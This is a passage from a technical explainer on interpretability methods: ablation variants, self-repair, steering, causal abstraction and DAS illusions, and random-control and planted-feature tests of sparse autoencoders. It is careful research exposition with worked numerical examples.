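If a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of from one day towards the other. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Earlier research had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues saw those only when they moved the activation in a layer close to the output.

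They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day would describe the days fairly well, although it would miss their order. But days of the week are already separate categories, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

### When a poor category is still useful

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues don't require a category to match a unique set of parts in the network. Some of the mismatched categories above still help people predict or change a model's behaviour. For example, someone who assumes that Llama-3.1-8B counts correctly around the calendar will predict 82% of its answers to questions about months up to twelve ahead. Moving a day to another day's place on the weekday circle changes a model's answer, whether or not the points between the days mean anything.

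This defence is weakest on inputs unlike those the researcher studied. The song-title label described neuron 221 on Quora questions but not on Wikipedia sentences. That may not matter to someone who only wants to sort more Quora questions, but it matters a lot for a monitor that looks for harmful requests, because people may write new requests to avoid detection.

The calendar account has the same weakness. On questions about adding twelve months or fewer, most of the model's errors occur when the answer goes past December, as in "two months after December". The addition account can explain this because the model has to convert sums above 12 back to a month, whereas counting around a circle treats December like any other month. When the model answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, Feucht and colleagues still found the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of their tests,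 so the model had often added correctly and failed only at the conversion.

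## Testing units by intervening on them

Suppose a chatbot's activations are strong in a certain direction whenever it refuses a request. Activity in that direction might cause the refusals, or an earlier layer might detect harmful requests and cause both the refusals and the activity. Joshi and colleagues point out that both explanations fit the observations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the activity in that direction and see whether the chatbot's answers change.

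There are three main ways to do this. A stronger test requires a more exact prediction, as these predictions for a unit labelled "red" show:

| Intervention | Prediction | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate: remove the unit's activity | The model gets worse at reporting red objects | The model depends on the unit for these inputs | What information the unit carries |
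| Amplify: increase the unit's activity | The model reports red more often | Changing the unit can control the answer | Whether the unit normally does this |
| Swap: copy in the unit's value from another input | With the value from a blue cube, the answer for a red egg becomes "blue egg" | The unit carries colour separately from shape | Whether other units carry it too, and whether the result holds for new inputs |

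An ablation can lower a model's accuracy just by disrupting it, whereas a swap has to produce one particular new answer.

### Three ways to switch a unit off

The simplest ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on the unit's average activation. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and a later neuron subtracts 10 from it. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but setting the activation to zero makes it −10.

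Mean ablation instead replaces the unit's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes information that varies between those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, in which the correct answer is the name that has appeared only once. The model needs the information that the other name is repeated. This is true in every sentence of the task, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved it, and they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. An average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, a unit that is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones may have a mean close to 0.

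Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another, usually unrelated, input. The value is realistic, but it may not fit the rest of the model's activity. For example, a head might signal a repeated name in a sentence that has none. The effect also depends on which input supplies the value, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts.

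All three methods can also change how the model rescales its activations. Before calculating its scores, a model divides the residual vector by a factor that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the correct token's logit when nothing else responds to the ablation:

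change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's own contribution

Here r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of that. If r is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If r is 1.06, removing it raises the logit by 0.07, so the head seems harmful even though it was helping.

Rushing and Nanda measured r for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. They found that r was above 1 for about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

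### When other parts take over

GPT-2 Small has three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, normally about 3.56, fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but eight other heads took over. Before the ablation, only four of these backup heads had behaved much like name movers.

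This result alone understates how much the name movers matter. When Wang and colleagues changed only what each name mover sends directly to the output, the logit difference fell sharply. Researchers therefore distinguish a unit's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the output, from its total effect, which includes how later parts of the model respond. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

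Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation when they found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The compensation was strongest when they ablated the model's middle layers, but even then it did not fully restore the lost logit.

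Some of this apparent repair doesn't involve a backup. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of it. Another cause is erasure, in which a later part cancels some of what an earlier part wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families also partly cancel the previous layer's output when nobody has ablated anything. Each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A model's response to an ablation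 may therefore be part of its ordinary processing.

Compensation also varies a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original effect. Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still find the most important units, because a few matter far more than the rest, but it may misjudge borderline ones. Ablating units in groups can help, as it did with the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an".

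### Amplifying a unit

Amplification, or steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

If larger values of α make a chatbot refuse more often, the direction can control refusal, but the model may not normally use it to refuse. Joshi and colleagues note that such a direction might mix several concepts, such as refusal and politeness, or work through a shortcut. The case for the direction is stronger if it also works on other kinds of text, doesn't change unrelated behaviour and combines predictably with other changes.

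Steering often requires values far above normal. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is because the next layer removes part of what the researcher adds. These values can cause effects that never occur in ordinary use, so a steering result is more convincing if it appears at values the model reaches by itself.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A swap can test a whole proposed algorithm as well as a single label. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching changes to both have matching effects. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and chooses two inputs, a base and a source. While both systems process the base, the researcher replaces the variable and its matching part with their values from the source. The outputs should still agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often they do:

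IIA = number of swaps where the outputs agree / number of swaps

Suppose a network takes three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if a and b are both 1 or if c is 1. A researcher proposes that the network first calculates v = a AND b, then v OR c, and that neuron N stores v. In fact, N stores only a, and another neuron stores b.

| Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap |
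|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree for 56 of the 64 possible pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 87.5% even though the proposal is wrong. Many swaps can't expose the mistake, because the output is always 1 when the base has c = 1. The outputs agree for only six of the 12 pairs where the swap should change the output. An average IIA can therefore hide serious errors if most swaps are easy to get right.

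If N did store v, the IIA would be 100%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm with a perfect score to be a faithful explanation of the network under the swaps tested. It may not be the only such explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found several algorithms with perfect scores for the same tiny network.

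### Searching for the right direction

Swapping single neurons fails if the network stores a variable across several of them. Suppose a cat produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and a car produces (1, −1). A researcher wants to remove the cat from a picture by copying in the "cat" value from a picture of a car. Copying the first neuron changes nothing, and copying the second turns the cat into a car. The researcher has to swap along a direction v of length one instead:

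new activation = base activation + (source reading − base reading) × v

Each reading is the dot product of v with that input's activations. With v = (0.71, 0.71), the cat's reading is 1.41 and the car's is 0. The swap gives (0, 0), which represents neither a cat nor a car.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in a layer's activations that correspond to the variables of an algorithm. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. DAS rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen coordinates between two inputs and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

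### Swaps that open an unused pathway

DAS looks for any direction that produces the right outputs, which may not be one the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

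The third unit copies x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher swaps along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a mixture of the first two units, with a base of 1 and a source of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, so the network seems to store x along this direction, but the swap did not change the third unit. The output changed because variation in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second one.

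Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. Copying the signal for name order from one sentence to the other should make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction inside an MLP block that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, where they expected the signal to be. They then repeated the copying along each direction after removing the part of it that couldn't affect later computation.

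| Activity copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP block had a substantial effect even though copying the whole block did not help, and removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The problem can easily arise in MLP blocks. This one has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect the output.

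Wu and colleagues reply that the check can also reject a good direction. In the toy network, they removed the disconnected part from the third unit's direction, and the swap from 1 to 5 then gave only 1.8. But they left the remaining direction at less than half its original length. Rescaled to length one, it gives 5 again. The misleading direction also passes when rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

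They also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85% in their own work with another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, and three parts with an effect this large could together change the answer.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that these directions reflect real facts about the network, since the toy network can be seen as copying x in two ways and nothing in the mathematics favours one set of axes. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but in a real transformer the alternative axes would have to mix the activity of an MLP block with the residual stream. They find it implausible that so many MLP blocks contain two hidden copies of a signal that normally cancel out. Their comparison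 with the whole block is useful on either view, because it shows whether the effect depends on separating signals that normally occur together.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS usually allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear mappings between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main one is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself and set new activations that make the network give the required answer.

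They also trained such mappings between the Pythia language models and an algorithm that completes sentences about two people by checking the order of the names. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, the score for a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. They see this as intuitive support for linear mappings, but they can't justify the restriction formally, and a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have non-linear ones. The restriction is therefore reasonable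 for language models, but it rests on an assumption about how they store information that a high IIA can't confirm.

A second reply is to test the mapping on inputs that weren't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn one that works beyond their examples.

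### Carrying a result over to new inputs

An intervention gives direct evidence only about the inputs the researcher tested. Joshi and colleagues draw on the theory of transportability, which studies when a causal effect measured in one setting should hold in another. To extend a result to a new setting, the researcher has to say what differs between the two settings and why the relevant mechanism should stay the same.

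Suppose every positive text in an experiment is about holidays and every negative one is about illness. Swapping a direction might change the sentiment, the topic or both, and researchers couldn't tell which, however many similar texts they tested. They also couldn't predict how the swap would affect a complaint about a holiday. Including such complaints in the experiment would let them distinguish sentiment from topic. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and steering directions that became unreliable on unfamiliar text.

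They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for example because a paper called something "the circuit" after showing only that changing it affects the output.

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict which new inputs will cause errors. Wang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 Small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, so repeating both names should lead to more errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This is good evidence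 that the model relies on repetition, but their circuit doesn't fully explain the errors. Some of its heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that couldn't occur in the sentences they had used to find the circuit.

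## Testing the method on known answers and random controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The scan covered so many places that some passed the test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI research. In one, a simple probe distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, using activations from a BERT model with random weights.

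The salmon was a random control, a case in which there should be nothing to find. Interpretability researchers can make one by randomising the network they study or by keeping part of their own method random. They can also run a known-answer test, in which they plant the correct units and check whether the method recovers them. Intervention results need such checks too, because Sutter and colleagues' mappings reached perfect scores on models with random weights. Most of the recent tests concern sparse autoencoders, because nobody can check an autoencoder's latents against the true features of a language model.

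### Planting 3,200 directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a strength close to 1. They trained four types of SAE on the activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. Both settings matched how the data was made, an advantage no one has with a real model. They counted one of the original directions as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

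In one version of the data, every direction appeared equally often, in 0.625% of the vectors. In the other, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about three in a million. This uneven distribution is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| SAE type | Recovered with equal frequencies | Recovered with uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
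| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The reconstruction scores did not reveal these failures. All four types explained 71% of the variance when frequencies were uneven, and the three types that recovered almost nothing with equal frequencies still explained 67–73%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents for every vector, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

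### Why good reconstruction does not imply recovery

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average vector:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

Many different dictionaries can score well on this measure, including random ones. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it explains about 12% of the vector's squared length (0.35² ≈ 0.12). If 20 directions, chosen one after another, each explained 12% of what was left, together they would explain 92%, even if none of them was a planted direction.

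The results with uneven frequencies show that explained variance depends little on recovery. In that version, the most common 8% of planted directions account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Because the SAEs recovered mostly common directions, TopK had found the sources of nearly all activations and the other types had found the sources of roughly half, yet their explained variance was the same.

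This test is harsh in one respect, because the features interfere strongly with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about 0.45 in the reading of any other feature. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have readings above 1, the strength of a typical active feature, and an encoder that simply read off the true directions would often pick the wrong latents. TopK still reached 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover the directions, at least when all were equally common.

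### A larger planted test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Interference is lower, at about 0.21 by the same calculation. The difficulty comes from relationships between features. Most features belong to trees in which a child, such as "dog", can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active, and only one child of each parent can be active at once. Others tend to be active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

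None of the tested SAE types recovered the planted features perfectly. One type, matching pursuit, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each from the vector before choosing the next. It reconstructed the vectors well without learning the planted features, because it used latents to fit the interference. A better encoder can therefore improve the reconstruction score without bringing the dictionary closer to the planted features.

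The two teams disagree about which type is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted directions most closely, but they did not test plain TopK. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAE types on the same benchmark, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. With 20 active latents, the average planted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with its nearest TopK latent and 0.31 with its nearest Matryoshka latent. The teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so a ranking from one planted test may not hold in another, even on the same data.

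### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Real activations come without a list of true directions. For these, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they kept one part random:

- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
- Nearly frozen decoder: each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
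- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, but the thresholds and the directions are learned.

The ordinary SAE should easily beat these controls on any measure that shows whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. The team used three such measures besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model described each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Sparse probing tested how well the single best latent could identify a property such as a text's language. Causal editing copied selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but doesn't change its answer that people in Paris speak French.

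The best control scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On sparse probing it scored 0.69 against 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. These figures come from different controls, so a breakdown is more informative. This one is for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
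|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder improved only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In a later layer of the same model, the controls scored 0.49–0.51 and the trained SAE scored 0.51, but this match shows little because the SAE could barely edit anything there.

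Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore usually helps, but often by less than people would expect if it turned random directions into real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of SAEs.

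### What a frozen control can rule out

If a control with random directions scores as well as a trained SAE, the score isn't evidence that the SAE's directions are right. The SAE may still have learned good directions that the measure doesn't detect.

Which part stayed random also matters. Sparse probing depends only on when latents activate, which a trained encoder still controls when the decoder is frozen. The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence about its directions. Those directions also carried some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. This raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

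The nearly frozen decoder is harder to interpret. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and a direction that has turned that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with something new:

new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is high. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting points. This shows that the latents can't line up closely with the feature, but they might still learn a lot about it.

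The team's results with tighter limits suggest that learning accounts for much of the performance. With completely frozen directions, drawn uniformly at random, the editing score was 0.56. It rose to 0.68 when the directions could turn by up to 18 degrees, and to 0.73 when they could turn by up to 37 degrees. Sparse probing scores barely changed between the 18-degree and 37-degree limits.

Korznikov and colleagues chose this control, which holds every latent near its starting direction, because ordinary training looked similar at first. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had hardly moved, and ended at 0.86. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that some latents in TopK transcoders move much further by the end of training. The encoder directions of latents that matched one of the model's own neurons ended up almost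 at right angles to where they began. The other latents had a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, which suggests that they are partly arbitrary. The control may imitate these latents better than it imitates the ones that matter most.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in others they used the models as they were before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version. A language model then described 100 latents per SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether the correct tokens had been marked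 in new examples.

Heap and colleagues found that, in many settings, descriptions of latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, especially for larger models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The description scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That last result helps explain the others. A network with random weights still turns the same token into the same starting vector each time, so a latent can learn to respond to one word, and "responds to the word *however*" is an accurate description. Random layers need not destroy this structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of the same number of new ones:

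W(2d₁ + d₂) = 2(Wd₁) + Wd₂

In small simulations, random MLPs even seemed to make their inputs sparser, although Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They did find a difference by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on one token. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as it should if the latents there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The description scores did not reflect this difference between the latents of trained and random models.

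Some methods pass this kind of control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a model's raw dimensions, without training an SAE. The same search found none of the 175 target features in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B.

### Measures that do respond to training

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SAEBench, using TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. Description scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, consistent with Heap and colleagues' results. The trained model scored much higher on most other measures, especially sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR).

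SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They then remove the SAE latents most closely linked to gender and test it on a balanced set:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

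If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses one classifier for each of several classes. Researchers remove the latents for one class, then subtract the average drop in accuracy of the other classifiers from the drop for that class's classifier. The SAEs from the untrained model scored higher on TPP.

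These results are evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned, but weaker evidence that they divide it correctly. An ordinary probe on the residual stream, with no SAE, was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. Part of the SAEs' advantage on sparse probing could therefore arise because the trained model's activations contain more information. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed the measures to compare SAEs on one model, not across different models.

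### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the measures now in SAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin had helped to build. SCR and TPP did badly on all three of the audit's tests:

- Repetition: Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different seeds. When TPP removed ten latents, the standard deviation of its score was 39% of the average. SCR was steadier, at 4.4%.
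- Progress during training: when the measures removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.
- Known answers: on SynthSAEBench data, TPP with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the planted features. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing did better, with scores that generally rose with true recovery. A newer version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. But scores can be too close to the maximum to separate better SAEs from worse ones. On the simplest planted tasks, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, although the average similarity between latents and planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin estimates that, for one widely used SAE, two single-run scores for probing with one latent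 must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and their trained SAE was smaller, at 0.03.

Chanin also ran the measures on two damaged versions of a trained SAE. One had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of latents active. The other kept every latent's activations but gave each latent another latent's direction.

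| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SCR | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the measures distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one. Two of them never use the latents' directions, so they can't detect when every direction is wrong.

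### Weighing the controls together

The audit weakens the evidence from the Pythia-1B comparison. SCR, one of the two measures on which the trained model was furthest ahead, is unreliable. TPP is unreliable too, so the odd result that the untrained model did better on it is no great cause for concern. The remaining evidence comes mainly from sparse probing, which is more reliable but measures only whether information is present in the latents' activations.

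Description scores do worst in these tests. They barely differ between trained and random models, between trained and nearly frozen directions, or between correct and shuffled directions. A good score still means that a description predicts when a latent is active, so the description is a useful label. But the score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

Causal editing is the most demanding of the measures that remained after the audit, because it depends on both the directions and the model's response. Shuffled directions fail it, and completely frozen ones score low. However, a nearly frozen decoder can score as well as a trained one, so a good score does not show that the latents point along the network's own features. Chanin could not check this measure against planted features, because editing requires a real language model.

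A comparison with fully random weights is an easy test to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific controls, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained model. For example, if a latent for sarcasm still appears when one block is randomised, that block probably isn't needed to produce it.

### Chess games, compiled programs and planted quirks

Planted vectors can test whether a method finds directions, but no network computes with them. A more realistic test is to train a network on a task with known variables. In chess, the position of every piece is known, so a researcher can check whether some latent is active exactly when a knight is on f3. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted far more of this structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They note that language differs from chess because words are already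 rare and meaningful, so even a random network starts from interpretable input.

A researcher doesn't know how a trained chess model works inside, but can use a compiler to build a model whose workings are known. *Tracr*, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often the letter "x" has appeared so far, the researcher knows which attention head gathers the letters and where the network stores the count. A method for finding circuits should then return those parts and no others.

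However, compiled networks are unusually tidy. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, with no superposition unless researchers compress the network afterwards, and the weights look nothing like trained weights. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains networks to follow a chosen program internally, using swaps like those for testing causal abstraction, so researchers know the answer but the weights look more natural.

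Researchers can also train an existing language model to have a particular quirk, then check whether a method finds it, for instance by counting how many of the most active SAE latents relate to the quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results depend strongly on how the quirk was trained in. A method's success may therefore be due as much to the training recipe as to the method itself.

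### A microprocessor as a test case

In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip design used in early Apple and Atari machines. They could record all 3,510 transistors without error while the simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers had designed the chip, so a correct description of it was available, from individual logic gates up to the registers that store numbers and the unit that does arithmetic.

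Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, much as researchers ablate a neuron. Nearly half of the removals had no effect, about as many stopped all three games, and a small number stopped only one. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it depends on the operation that was removed. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong fails without it would therefore misdescribe its function, even though the ablation result is accurate.

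Other methods had mixed results. One found transistors whose activity varied closely with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, even though they had no direct role in setting it. Another, which like an SAE breaks activity down into a few components, found the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but did not lead to an understanding of the chip.

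A chip has far fewer parts than a brain or a language model, and its engineers arranged them in clean modules, which evolution and training don't necessarily produce. These differences might make a chip easier to understand than a trained network, or they might make it less suited to methods designed for noisy, redundant systems. The chip also ran only three games, which are a narrow set of behaviours. The same ablations might have pointed to the right functions if it had run programs that each tested one instruction.

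### How far planted results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and the planted data are built to satisfy it. An SAE type that fails on these data is unlikely to work on real activations, where the assumption may be false. Researchers still need to check a failure under other settings, as the conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs show.

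Success on such a test is weaker evidence than failure. TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. On real activations, the trained version had no clear advantage over the frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success came from the simplified set-up.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in real models, which makes its planted data more persuasive. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka SAEs had good latents despite poor reconstruction, as they do on Gemma 2 2B. Such matches are a reason to trust the benchmark for comparing similar designs. They are weaker evidence that a language model's features resemble the planted ones, because different kinds of feature could produce the same patterns. Every planted feature in SynthSAEBench lies along a single direction,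 so even a perfect score would not show how an SAE handles a feature with more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

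## Checking whether the same features return

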